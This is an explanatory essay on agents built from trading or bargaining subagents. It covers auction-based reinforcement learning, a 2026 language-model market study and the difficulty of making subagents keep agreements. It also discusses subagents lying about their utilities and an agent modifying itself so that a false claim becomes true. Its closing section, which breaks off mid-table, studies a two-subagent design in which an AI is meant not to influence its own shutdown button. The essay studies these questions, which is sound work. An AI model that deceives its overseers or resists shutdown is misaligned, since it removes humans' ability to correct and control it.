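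Competition would eliminate the profits in the table. A second drafter, as good as the first, could bid 6 for the outline and still make 2. If each stage is sure to succeed and there is no penalty for delay, competition pushes every bid up to 10, the amount the story will eventually bring in, and every profit falls to zero. A subagent's wealth then reflects what it earned before bids reached 10.

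### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

John Holland used a chain of this kind in the bucket brigade, an algorithm he published in 1985. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber recount its history in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Holland's subagents were simple rules that each posted a message whenever a message of a certain form appeared. Each rule had a "strength", which served as its wealth and determined its bid. The winning rules paid the rules that had been active one step earlier and set up the conditions for them to act. An outside critic added strength to the active rules when the system did something useful, and new rules replaced bankrupt ones.

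Holland's system could create money from nothing, so bids could rise without any rise in reward. In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system in which money entered only as outside reward and left only through consumption. But its subagents could still take money from one another and spend it in ways that did not help the whole agent.

Eric Baum closed that gap with property rights. In his Hayek machine, named after the economist Friedrich Hayek, only the current owner of the right to act can sell it, and the highest bidder gets it. Bids are separate from wealth, so a subagent does not automatically bid more as it gets richer. Rich subagents create offspring, give them starting money, and take a share of their profits. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum claimed that the price of acting comes to estimate the future reward, that the market picks the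 subagent with the highest estimate, and that a newcomer can enter only if it has a higher expected utility than its direct competitors.

Baum tested the machine on Blocks World, a simulated task in which it had to copy a stack of coloured blocks by moving blocks between other stacks. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), he reports that the machine learned to solve such problems at any size, given simple features of the scene and some reward along the way.

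Kwee and colleagues struggled to repeat this when they rebuilt a later version of the machine. They began with five hand-written rules known to solve the problem together, and the system built stacks 20 blocks high within 800 attempts. When they then let the subagents reproduce without mutation, progress slowed sharply. Kwee and colleagues suspected the rule that lets a new subagent bid slightly more than everyone else. Newcomers therefore always won, and interrupted a team that already worked. When the system had to find its own rules, it typically stopped improving at stacks of five. Kwee and colleagues had changed some details, such as allowing only one rule per subagent, so the original may have been more stable than their version. But they concluded that keeping the machine stable "still seems to remain an art".

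### Auctions with an optimal equilibrium

None of these systems came with a proof that subagents pursuing their own profit would maximise the reward. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues supplied part of such a proof in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (2020) by changing the auction. When winners pay their own bids, each subagent has a reason to bid less than winning is worth to it. Chang and colleagues used a Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid.

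Suppose a draft is worth 10 to the reviser. Whatever the others do, the reviser can't do better than to bid 10. Bidding 12 instead changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then the reviser pays more than the draft is worth to it. Bidding 8 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between 8 and 10, and then the reviser misses a profit.

What winning is worth depends on the next auction. A subagent that wins now gets

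immediate reward + γ × highest bid at the next step − second-highest bid now,

where γ is a discount for delay, equal to 1 if delay costs nothing. Now suppose that every subagent bids the total reward the whole agent could expect if that subagent acted now and the best subagent acted at every later step. The highest bidder is then always the right one to act, so the agent follows an optimal policy. Chang and colleagues prove that these bids are a Nash equilibrium, which means that no subagent can gain by changing its own bid while the others keep theirs.

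The payments don't always balance, however, because the seller receives the highest bid while the buyer pays the second-highest. If the reviser bids 100 for the draft and its nearest rival bids 8, the drafter receives 100 but the reviser pays only 8, and no one pays the other 92. The drafter will then bid far too much for outlines, and the overbidding spreads back along the chain. To fix this, Chang and colleagues give every subagent a duplicate that can do exactly the same work. The two value winning equally, so at equilibrium the top two bids are equal and the buyer pays what the seller receives.

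The result holds under several conditions:

- Each subagent has one fixed skill, and the policy is optimal only among those that the available skills allow.
- The current state contains everything that matters for the future.
- Every skill has at least two owners.
- The subagents already know what winning is worth to them.
- They settle on this equilibrium and not on another.

The last condition is the hardest to secure. Chang and colleagues give an example with two subagents, for whom winning is worth 1 and 2. If the worse subagent bids 100 and the better one bids 0, the worse one wins, pays nothing and gains 1. The better one would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid. In tasks that end after a fixed number of steps, such cases can be ruled out by assuming that no subagent makes a bid if another bid would never leave it worse off and would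 sometimes leave it better off. If the subagents apply this reasoning repeatedly, only the optimal equilibrium remains.

Duplicates help here too, but the bad equilibrium remains if the first subagent's duplicate also bids 0. In an experiment on images, Chang and colleagues gave both copies the same bidding parameters. A bid of 100 would then usually meet another bid of about 100, and the winner would pay about 100 for something worth 1.

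Subagents that learn from their profits will learn to underbid if that raises their profits. In a test by Chang and colleagues, the agent had to walk along a row of six positions, with a reward of 0.8 only at the far end. With a first-price auction and no duplicate subagents, the subagents learned to bid almost nothing, and the agent failed to find the best policy. This counts against Wolpert and Tumer's earlier argument that a designer does not need auctions to draw out honest bids, because the designer sets the parts' goals.

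The Vickrey version also had trouble in this test. The subagents' bids were partly random, so the top two bids differed even when there were duplicates. This difference added money to the market, and the subagent for walking backwards outbid the one for walking forwards. The version that learned fastest avoided adding money by passing only the second-highest bid to the seller. With duplicates, this version also did well on larger tasks. It learned to straighten rotated and shifted images of digits so that a separate program could read them, with an average score of 0.933 out of 1. In a two-room maze, it adapted faster than a single learner with the same skills when the reward moved to a different goal.

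These experiments show that the subagents can learn to bid well in small tasks. The theorem describes only what happens once they are all at the equilibrium, so it does not establish that they will learn to bid well. Chang and colleagues list the learning dynamics of such markets as an open problem.

### Hypotheses that must keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, dispense with the chain of payments and study an agent that faces a long series of separate decisions. Each of its subagents is a hypothesis about how to act. For every decision, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward between 0 and 1. The agent chooses an option and gives its own estimate of the reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call it a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

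- On average and in the long run, its estimates are no higher than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate infinitely often, the agent keeps testing it by doing what it recommends. By the rounds in which the agent rejects it, the tests must show a total of rewards minus promises that falls without limit.

The first condition is weak by itself, because an agent could meet it by always choosing the worst option and expecting very little. But suppose that one option always gives a reward of 0.6. A hypothesis that recommends this option and predicts 0.6 is always right, so the agent may reject it only finitely many times. From some point on, the agent's estimates must therefore be at least 0.6, and by the first condition it must then receive at least that much on average.

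An auction produces such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward, and the agent uses the winning bid as its estimate of that reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n × i²) in round n for the hypothesis in place i on the list. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit, so even one that has failed often can eventually afford another test. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so these tests become too rare to matter on average.

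Suppose that in each round the agent can choose between the sure 0.6 and a new, far-off binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0 and which it has no time to compute. One hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.9, although the digit earns only 0.5 on average. If this hypothesis comes first on the list, it receives about 14.4 in allowances over a million rounds. It must bid more than 0.6 to win, so it loses at least 0.1 on average with each win and can expect to win no more than about 144 times. Without the cap on its bids, it could promise 0.9 for ever and win every round. With the cap, a hypothesis that keeps promising too much loses control over later decisions. The allowances for all hypotheses total less than 24 over the million rounds, and the agent's estimates cannot exceed its rewards by more than that in total.

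Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the agent can quickly identify an option that pays at least some amount, it will earn at least that amount on average in the long run. Likewise, if an option's payoffs look random to an agent with its computing power, its long-run average earnings will be at least the option's mean payoff. These guarantees have no deadline, and neither do those for Garrabrant and colleagues' market in mathematical statements. The agent also needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers. Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent that keeps facing real choices and doesn't always expect the maximum reward can't meet the conditions for every hypothesis computable within a given time limit while staying within that limit itself.

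The agent also ignores how its choices affect later decisions. If outlining a story earned nothing today and proofreading earned 0.1, it would learn to proofread every day and never write a story. The chain of payments is meant to solve this problem by letting the outliner sell its outline.

Oesterheld and colleagues do not measure their agent against a perfect maximiser, because in some problems no such maximiser can exist. Suppose an agent can take a certain reward of 1/2, or an option that yields 1 if the agent's own program chooses the certain reward and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice. If it were going to take the 1/2, the other option would be worth 1 and it should switch, but if it switched, that option would be worth 0. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 1/2, because the other option yields 0 every time the agent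 tries it.

### Selling the whole world or pieces of it

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, combine the chain of payments with bids capped by wealth. In what they call a deep market, the only thing for sale is the right to act on the whole world and collect the reward. This right passes from owner to owner, like the novelist's story. The subagents are arbitrary programs from a list that may be infinite. Nothing guarantees that such a program will bid in its own interest, so without a cap one of them could bid more than it has.

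The cap lets a rich subagent shut out better ones. When the owner of the world also wins the next auction, it pays its bid to itself, so staying in control is free. An owner with $100 can bid $100 every time and keep out a challenger with $50, however much more reward the challenger would bring in. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest charging the owner a small fraction of its wealth as rent at every step. At a rent of 1 per cent, an idle owner's wealth drops below $50 after 69 steps, and the challenger can then outbid it. But an owner that earns 60 cents a step can keep about $60 indefinitely, because its earnings cover its rent. It will go on outbidding a challenger with $50 that could have earned $5 a step, and will lose control only when another subagent has enough money to outbid it.

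In the deep market, each bidder must also value the whole world. In a wide market, the state of the world consists of separate goods, and the subagents buy quantities of them. A subagent that makes steel buys only iron ore and needs to know only the price of steel. If each unit of ore yields half a unit of steel and steel sells for 6 a unit, the subagent can pay up to 3 for a unit of ore. Several subagents can act at once, each on its own property. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh expect a wide market to work much better than a deep one because the subagents can be simpler.

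A single auction can't set prices for many goods at once, because the value of ore to a buyer may depend on whether that buyer can also get coal. The prices must ensure that every good is sold, no buyer pays more for a bundle than it is worth to them, and each buyer gets the bundle they like best at those prices. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh assume a procedure that finds these prices, and note that computing them is often intractable. It is also unclear how to divide up a world that the subagents only partly observe.

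A deep market can provably compute whatever an ordinary neural network computes, with one subagent for each layer. In the proof, only subagents that already have the right settings have money. The proof therefore shows that a market could represent the network, but leaves open whether trading would ever arrive at that representation.

### A market of language-model agents

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, June 2026) reports a much larger test of the payment chain, using markets in which all the subagents run on the same language model. The model's parameters stay frozen, and the subagents differ in their prompts, the written instructions the model receives. One part of a subagent's prompt determines when it wakes up, and another determines what it does. Subagents that are awake bid in an auction. The winner acts and pays its bid to the previous winner, or to the house if it is the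 first. The last subagent to act receives the reward for completing the task.

When a new agent first becomes active, it bids slightly more than the highest competing bid, which guarantees it at least one test, and it keeps that bid permanently. Qi and colleagues found that these fixed bids worked better than letting the language model choose the bids, giving every agent the same bid, or making bids proportional to wealth, as Holland did.

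Between tasks, every subagent pays rent, and those with negative wealth go bankrupt and disappear. The language model then writes prompts for new subagents, either by varying the richest subagent's prompt, which Qi and colleagues call exploitation, or by correcting the prompts of bankrupt or poor ones, which they call exploration.

They tested the system on five tasks and compared it with complete agents, which had all the tools and could work on a problem from start to finish. The subagents in the market were more limited. In the mathematics task, for instance, each one planned, carried out or checked a single step and could write only a short text.

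| Task | Market | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for a complete agent |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 45.0% for a complete agent, 50.0% for a debate between limited agents |
| Scientific research | 20.0% at best, 8.5% on average | 5.0% at best and 1.8% on average for a self-improving complete agent |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for a complete agent, 80.2 for a specialised method |
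| Data transfer between clouds (cost, lower is better) | 657 at best, 673 on average | 930 for an evolutionary coding agent |

On MATH, the population started at 15.9 per cent, so the market did well with very limited parts. But only the best run beat the complete agent, whose score is the officially reported figure for the same language model. The average run fell 8 points short of that score. The scientific results come from 20 test questions, so the market's best score means four correct answers against one.

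To find out which part of the market mattered, Qi and colleagues removed its components one at a time in the financial task:

| Version | Average | Best run |
|---|---|---|
| Full market | 52.5% | 65.0% |
| Without the auction | 48.0% | 58.5% |
| Without exploitation | 33.5% | 60.0% |
| Without exploration | 26.0% | 40.0% |

This test also had 20 questions, so one question is worth 5 points. Removing the auction lowered the score by less than 5 points on average. Removing either source of new subagents lowered it by about four or five questions, and without exploration the market did worse than the untrained population, which had scored 45 per cent. The evidence that births and deaths improve the population is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the auction does. On MATH, multiplying the rent by ten or changing the size of the rewards lowered the average by 2 to 5 points.

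Qi and colleagues argue that fixed bids still come to reflect the value of acting. Subagents that bid too much go bankrupt, while those that bid too little make a profit and produce offspring that outbid and replace them. They prove that in a recurring situation, the top surviving bid ends up close to the value of the best possible subagent. The proof assumes that the prompt-writing step always has some chance of producing a nearly ideal subagent, but producing one is the hard part of the problem. It also assumes stable payoffs, although a subagent's income depends on a changing population of later bidders.

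Fixed bids also make credit less precise. If the novelist's reviser always bids 8, the drafter gets 8 for any draft that wakes the reviser, whether brilliant or dull. The drafter gains from better work only if that work wakes a subagent with a higher bid. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that each bid averages over all the occasions on which it wins.

The paper's appendices further qualify its results. If a subagent goes bankrupt during a training task, the program deletes it, restores the survivors to their earlier state and runs the task again, usually until nobody goes bankrupt. The survivors therefore do not bear their losses from the failed attempts. The scientific market succeeded in 11 of 40 training episodes, and descendants of one subagent were largely responsible for nine of those successes. In chip design, one of the eight solutions listed in the appendix is about two and a half times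 worse than the specialised method's.

The markets also involved more central planning than the paper's introduction suggests. Qi and colleagues chose the initial roles, such as planner and verifier. In the scientific task, they restricted who could give the final answer and prevented one role from acting twice in a row. In the data-transfer task, only finalizer subagents could bid near the end.

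Bankruptcy does not reliably remove subagents that collude. Suppose the novelist's drafter and reviser collude. They pay 5 for the outline and receive 10 from the magazine, so together they make 5 whatever the reviser pays the drafter. The reviser can keep overpaying a drafter that contributes nothing, as long as the reviser stays solvent. Qi and colleagues prove that a cartel is sure to die out if it and every smaller group within it lose money to the outside. They accept that a cartel that breaks even may survive and could become a monopoly.

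They did test one route to monopoly by adding a subagent with access to all four tools to the financial market. It multiplied briefly around the eleventh task, then shrank back to a single copy, while some specialists grew to between five and eight copies. Its prompt had filled with general cautions, whereas the specialists' prompts had each become more exact about one kind of search.

### What wealth buys

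In these markets, subagents can use their wealth to buy control over the agent's next action, and wealth can also determine which subagents survive and reproduce.

| Market | What sets a bid | What wealth does |
|---|---|---|
| Bucket brigade | The rule's strength | Buys control and keeps the rule alive |
| Hayek machine | A number separate from wealth | Pays for offspring |
| Vickrey auctions with duplicates | Whatever the subagent has learned to bid | Nothing, since profits serve only to train the bidders |
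| Bidding hypotheses and deep markets | The subagent's own valuation, capped by its wealth | Buys control |
| Language-model market | The competing bids when the subagent first woke up | Keeps the subagent alive and selects parents |

Where wealth buys control, a poor subagent with a good idea may have to wait. The allowance in the auction of hypotheses guarantees that it eventually gets a turn, but the wait is long for a hypothesis far down the list. With the allowance described above, the hundredth hypothesis receives only about 0.0014 over a million rounds, which is too little for a single serious bid.

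Where wealth decides survival, a poor subagent can act as often as a rich one until it goes bankrupt. The danger is that a subagent survives because of past luck rather than present usefulness. In the language-model market, a newcomer takes an incumbent's turns by bidding slightly more and keeps them until it runs out of money. Meanwhile, the incumbent earns nothing and still pays rent, so it may go bankrupt first even if it is better.

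Kwee and colleagues found a clear case in which wealth did not track usefulness. They gave their Hayek machine a small maze with food in the middle. Two positions in the maze looked identical but required moves in opposite directions, so the machine had to use a one-bit memory to tell them apart. After about 1,000 attempts, it had solved the maze, and its population of subagents, which had at times exceeded 1,000, had fallen to eight. All the bids had converged on 100, the value of the food, as expected when competition has removed the profits.

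Their wealth still ranged from about 104 to about 951. The poorest made the last move to the food, which every successful route required, while the richest made a move needed only on routes from one side. If the market had chosen parents by wealth, it would have favoured the richest over the poorest by nine to one. The machine also kept an unnecessary step. One subagent worked only when the memory was set to 1, so another sometimes had to set it first, and a third later set it back to 0. Each recovered its bid from the next buyer, so the market did not push them out.

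## Whether the parts of one agent can keep agreements

In an internal market, the program that runs the auctions collects each payment immediately, so no subagent has to trust another. A contract between subagents usually requires one of them to give something up later. In the pizza contract, David may lose a veto he still wants to use, and in Ngo's cake example, whoever loses the coin toss gets nothing. Wentworth and Lorell assume that such agreements bind, and conclude that the subagents merge into one maximiser. Ngo expects the loser to break the deal, and the subagents to lie about their utilities while negotiating it.

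Ngo illustrated the problem with a married couple. If each spouse decides some matters alone, their decisions will sometimes clash, and a single consistent plan would be better for both. They could achieve this by putting one spouse in charge, on condition that this spouse weighs the other's interests. But a spouse with complete control no longer has a reason to honour that condition. Ngo therefore expects both to keep some power and accept the waste their clashes cause. Whether subagents must do the same depends on what could hold them to an agreement.

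### Removing the power to renege

The surest way to make an agreement hold is to leave the loser unable to act on its regret. John and David could let the random draw in their contract delete David's veto, so that he couldn't block anything even if he wanted the veto back. A designer could get the same effect by fixing the subagents' weights in code that they cannot change. An agent that can rewrite itself could also do this, as long as no subagent can later reverse the change.

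A reader of Ngo's essay described how two separate AI systems could commit to an agreement. They jointly supervise the construction of a new system, check that it runs the agreed program, hand over their resources and shut down, so neither is left to renege. Ngo replied that this works only if the original systems have explicit utility functions that can be combined. If a system's goals are spread through a neural network that nobody can interpret, its partner can inspect the code and still not know what those goals are. He suggested that companies can merge fairly easily because their goal, shareholder value, is simple enough to state.

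### Lying about what one wants

A binding contract can still rest on false reports. Suppose the novelist's writer and idler have equal bargaining powers, and a failed negotiation wastes the day. As before, each values a day of its own activity at 10 and a split day at 6. The agent applies Nash's rule to whatever utilities they report. Here is what each really gets:

| Reported value of a split day | Resulting bargain | Writer | Idler |
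|---|---|---|---|
| Both report 6 | Split the day | 6 | 6 |
| Writer reports 6, idler 4.5 | Split with probability 10/11, otherwise rest | 5.45 | 6.36 |
| Both report 4.5 | Toss a coin between writing and resting | 5 | 5 |

The idler gains by claiming that half a day's rest is worth little to it. If both subagents understate what half a day is worth to them, the split looks worse than a coin toss, so they get the coin toss and both lose. The idler can also cause the coin toss alone by understating too much, for example by reporting 2.

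The same reader suggested that the parties could ignore each other's reports and infer the real utilities from other evidence, such as records of how each system was trained. Ngo doubted this, because efforts to deceive can grow along with efforts to detect deception. Subagents may find deception easier to detect because they share many memories. But an agent that can modify itself can also make its lie true. Ngo's example is an agent that claims it will be very angry if it gets no cake, and then modifies itself so that it really would be.

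*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* gives conditions under which lying is no longer a barrier. Its players can make both their commitments and their disclosures of private information depend on what the others do. Each reveals what it knows and plays its part if the others do the same. If one deviates, the others punish it and tell it nothing. Any efficient outcome can then be an equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what it could secure with the information it has. Without conditional disclosure, an outcome must also give every player a reason to report honestly. The writer and the idler could use this method if each could show the other its utility function and could not fake it.

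### Repeated dealings

Subagents that cannot bind themselves may still keep agreements because they will meet again. In the two offers that changed Wentworth's mind, either Alice or Bob pays $1 and the other receives $3, with equal chances of either role. Suppose such offers keep coming, and both go back to vetoing everything if either ever refuses to pay. Whoever pays today loses $1 but keeps an arrangement worth $1 on average for each later offer. If the chance of another offer is always δ, the expected number of later offers is δ/(1 − δ), so paying is worthwhile if δ is at least one half.

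The size of the payment matters as much as the chance of meeting again. With δ at 0.9, the arrangement is worth $9 to each of them, so each will pay $1 when their turn comes but would not make a single payment of $10 to preserve it.

### Today's self and tomorrow's

The psychiatrist George Ainslie developed the fullest account of bargaining inside a person without an enforcer. His subagents are the same person at different times. As *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) reports, Ainslie suggested in 1992 that willpower results from a kind of cooperation within the person. It is needed because people discount future rewards hyperbolically:

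value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

Here k measures impatience. If k is 1 per day, someone offered 60 now or 100 tomorrow values the first at 60 and the second at 100/2 = 50, so she takes the 60. Five days earlier, she valued the same rewards at 60/6 = 10 and 100/7 ≈ 14.3, so she preferred to wait for the 100. Her preference flips half a day before the smaller reward is due.

An exponential discounter never reverses her preference. If each day of delay halved a reward's value, the two rewards would be worth 60 and 50 on the day and about 1.9 and 1.6 five days earlier. The hyperbolic discounter does not act as one maximiser over time, and a dealer could exploit her by charging her to swap the smaller reward for the larger one, then charging her again five days later to swap back.

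Now suppose that the choice recurs every five days, and that she treats this choice and the next four as one. Taking the smaller reward every time is worth

60 × (1 + 1/6 + 1/11 + 1/16 + 1/21) ≈ 82.1,

and waiting every time is worth

100 × (1/2 + 1/7 + 1/12 + 1/17 + 1/22) ≈ 83.0.

Waiting wins narrowly. With four choices instead of five, it would lose by 78.5 to 79.2.

But she can decide only today's choice, and her later selves will decide the rest. From where she stands today, the possibilities are worth:

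| | Later selves wait | Later selves take the 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait today | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| Take the 60 today | 93.0 | 82.1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all of them would rather everyone cooperated than everyone defected. Each later self faces the same payoffs in turn, so the game is repeated.

On Ainslie's account, cooperation survives because each choice sets a precedent. If she takes the 60 today, her next self will remember the lapse, expect its own successors to give in, and see no point in waiting. With five choices in view, waiting is worthwhile only if a lapse would cut the chance of waiting on each later occasion by more than 91 percentage points. With ten, the threshold is 61 points. This self-control therefore depends on looking far ahead and remembering lapses. It also needs a series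 with no known end. If the end were known, the last self would take the 60, the self before it would have no later cooperation to protect and would take it too, and so on back to the first.

A lapse may cause later lapses, or it may only reveal a weakness that was already there. If it only reveals a weakness, taking the 60 is bad news about her future but does not make that future worse. Ainslie's account requires later selves to consult the record when they choose. A self that can excuse today as a special case, such as a birthday, can hope for the 93.0.

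### Cooperating with the dead

The philosopher Michael Bratman objected in 1995 that the earlier self is gone by the time the later one chooses, so the later self would be cooperating with the dead. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* replies that this is odd but not decisive. David Gauthier, for instance, defended the rule that you should keep an assurance if keeping it leaves you no worse off than if you had never given it, even if the other party has died. Ainslie's account offers a simpler answer, since each self waits in order to influence its successors, and it does not matter whether its predecessors benefit.

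The article itself raises a different objection, using the example of a coffee break. Before the break, you would most like to watch one episode of a television series, and you would rather watch none than two. After one episode, you would rather watch a second than stop. If you foresee this and have no willpower, you will watch none. Yet you prefer one episode to none both before and during the break, so both selves would gain from a resolution to stop after one.

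If the later self counts as a separate agent, however, it never made the resolution. It is like a farmer who returns from a rest to find that his neighbour has finished harvesting his field unasked and expects help in return. If the two selves are the same agent, that agent has changed its mind. This is like the neighbour no longer wanting help, in which case there is no point in forcing it on him. For the agreement to bind, the later self would have to accept the resolution as its own without letting its new preferences replace the old ones. According to the article, it is doubtful that any self could do both.

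The objection is weaker when applied to the writer and the idler. They exist at the same time, so each can make its own promise, and neither's goals change. Each only needs a reason to keep its promise when it would do better by breaking it.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) explains willpower without any bargain. Someone has a policy of drinking one glass of wine at dinner so that she can work afterwards, but halfway through the meal she would rather have a second. Bratman argues that the policy has a better claim to represent where she stands, because it organises her thought and action over time, whereas her wish for a second glass concerns only this evening. He also gives weight to regret. Normally, her present preference should override an old policy, and following the policy regardless would be "policy worship". But if she knows she would regret the second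 glass and be glad to have refused it, her present preference loses that authority.

Bratman's account works for temptation because the tempting preference is temporary. David's dislike of the swap from anchovy to pepperoni is permanent, so if he could reclaim his veto, he would not regret doing so unless John retaliated. The account therefore supports agreements between a person's earlier and later selves much better than agreements between parts that permanently want different things.

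Natalie Gold, a philosopher, argues in a chapter for the collection *Self Control and Rationality* that standard decision theory gives a series of momentary selves no rational way to exert willpower. She adds team reasoning, a theory of how people cooperate in groups, in which a team can be an agent, as can each of its members. Here the team is the person over time, and the members are the momentary selves. If each self asks what the whole person should do, it will wait for the 100. This produces something close to a merger, but only among selves that already think of themselves as members of the team.

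Your preferences in the television case might be incomplete, because your underlying desires leave open whether one episode or two is better. Both rankings then represent those desires equally well. Switching between the rankings can leave you with no television, which is worse than one episode on either ranking. *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* accepts that you then have a reason to stick with one ranking throughout, as a single maximiser would. But Petersen's rule would also exclude the dull coffee break, without requiring you to settle the ranking.

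### Loyalty to past selves

Ngo's coalitions also have to keep promises over time. In *Coalitional agency*, he acknowledges that later versions of an agent will face strong pressure to break commitments made by earlier ones. This pressure is strongest when the earlier versions were badly mistaken and keeping their commitments would mean giving up a lot. The earlier versions also usually weren't clever enough to rely on predicting whether later ones would comply.

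Ngo's tentative solution is an argument from symmetry. If I break my past self's commitments, what will stop my future self from breaking mine? Agents who reason this way might converge on a norm of keeping commitments without enforcement. Ngo adds that following the norm often takes little sacrifice, since a later self tends to have more resources and can satisfy an earlier one's wishes with a small share of them. He finds some support in updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned its present situation, and so in effect respects its past selves, including some that never existed.

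The symmetry argument resembles Ainslie's precedent and has the same weakness, which is that I would do even better if I broke this one commitment and my successors still kept all of mine. The norm is easier to follow when keeping a commitment takes little sacrifice, but that also makes it most reliable where least is at stake. Ngo does not claim to have shown that agents would converge on the norm, and finding out whether they would is a central goal of his research.

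### Racing to commit

The ability to make binding commitments can also do harm. In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents that choose purely by expected consequences. Such an agent gives in to credible threats, and it makes threats if it expects others to give in. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. If both throw out their wheels without knowing what the other has done, they crash.

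The race to commit depends more on what agents know than on clock time, because an agent yields to the commitments it knows about when it chooses. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it has thought the situation through, although all of them would benefit if everyone thought longer. Kokotajlo mentions a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and who luckily could not commit herself to doing it. If an agent's parts could make such commitments, committing early is one way the crude early goals that Ngo describes could secure their influence. Kokotajlo also thinks the pressure to commit early is constant when others can observe an agent's thoughts and bluffing is impossible, which may be normal for subagents that share a mind.

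Even parties that want only a fair deal can end up in conflict. Suppose that a split day is worth 8 to the writer and 5 to the idler, and that the other payoffs are as before. With equal bargaining powers, Nash's rule selects the split. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could get, so it selects splitting the day with probability 10/13 and resting otherwise, which is worth 6.15 to each. If the writer has committed itself to refusing less than its Nash payoff of 8, and the idler to refusing less than its Kalai-Smorodinsky payoff of 6.15, they waste the day and both get nothing.

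Two works from 2026 examine how better commitments might avoid this result. Both are about separate AI systems, but the same problem arises between subagents. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk describes commitments that depend on each other. For example, an AI system might cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma if and only if its partner has committed to the same strategy. The agenda warns that credible commitments could also lock in incompatible demands.

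In DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, an agent can make a partial commitment early, for example to a norm of impartial bargaining, and choose its full bargaining program after it has learned more. That program can take account of the other side's program, so the agent has options besides a rigid demand or surrender. The writer and the idler might first commit to meeting halfway whenever their demands clash. In the case above, they would then get 7.08 and 5.58 instead of nothing. But each would also have a reason to start with a larger demand, so the early commitment would have to limit the opening demands as well.

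An agent in DiGiovanni's model can also refuse to learn what the other has committed to. If the idler does this until it has made its own commitment, the writer gains nothing by rushing to commit first. But the writer can do the same, which brings back the risk of a crash, and subagents that share a memory may be unable to avoid learning each other's commitments. DiGiovanni assumes that commitments are fully credible and that neither side has private information. The model therefore helps subagents that can already bind themselves and be honest with each other, but it does not explain how they could come to do so. DiGiovanni does not assume that the two sides will reach an equilibrium.

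### Which agreements would produce a single maximiser

Subagents can merge their goals into one utility function when none of them can undo the agreed weights. Their goals must also be open to inspection, or the merged function will favour the subagents that misrepresent their goals most successfully. Both conditions are plausible for a system whose designer wrote each subagent's utility function and controls the code that combines them. They are much less plausible for a human mind, or for a trained network whose goals nobody can read. Partial commitments, even verifiable ones, bind the subagents to a way of bargaining but not to an outcome, so the agent is closer to Ngo's coalition than to a maximiser.

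Repeated dealings and loyalty to past selves hold a subagent to an agreement only while it would lose more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. When concessions are small and regular, this can be enough to make the subagents act much like one maximiser. A large concession will make them renegotiate, and the weights on their utilities may change.

Critch's policy for parts with different beliefs requires large concessions. After ten rainy days in a row, the idler has almost no weight left. It still expects mostly dry weather, but even by its own forecast it will need about 17 more days to match the writer's weight, and it will get no rest until then. If it could break the agreement and go back to splitting every day, only a very patient idler would keep the agreement.

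## A shutdown design built from two negotiating subagents

A designer who writes both the subagents' utility functions and the code that enforces their agreements avoids many problems of trust between subagents. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) describes an agent built this way and specifies how it should behave. It should work on a task until someone presses a shutdown button and then shut down, without trying to influence whether anyone presses it. Any new agents it builds should behave the same way. The bargain between its subagents can therefore be compared with this specification.

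The specification comes from a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues, who showed how hard it is to write a single utility function that meets it. Wentworth and Lorell keep that paper's simple model, in which the agent acts once, observes whether the button is pressed, and acts again. An action can be as large as building another agent.

The agent contains two expected utility maximisers. The task subagent's utility function, u₁, rewards work, and the shutdown subagent's, u₂, rewards shutting down. Either subagent can veto any action, and the agent then takes a default action. Wentworth and Lorell assume that someone has already written both utility functions, that the subagents can make binding contracts, and that the default is not the best outcome for either.

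The two subagents also plan for different futures:

- The task subagent maximises E[u₁ | do(button = unpressed), observations].
- The shutdown subagent maximises E[u₂ | do(button = pressed), observations].

### Taking the button as given

The do() notation, from causal modelling, means that something sets a variable from outside, regardless of its usual causes. A falling barometer is evidence of rain, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't make rain more likely. In this design, the task subagent plans as though the button is set to stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent as though it is set to be pressed, whatever anyone does. Under either assumption, nothing a subagent does can change the button's state, so neither will give up anything to change it.

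A critic of the proposal gave an example that shows why setting the button's state differs from learning about it. There are three equally likely cases. In the first, the button is pressed, and in the second it is not, with nothing else at stake in either. In the third, the agent wins a lottery that is worth 6 to the task subagent and −6 to the shutdown subagent, and it also gains control of the button. The subagents have to agree in advance what to do with the button if they win. Here is what each expects under ordinary conditional probabilities and under do():

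| Plan if the agent wins | Task subagent, conditional | Shutdown subagent, conditional | Task subagent, do() | Shutdown subagent, do() |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
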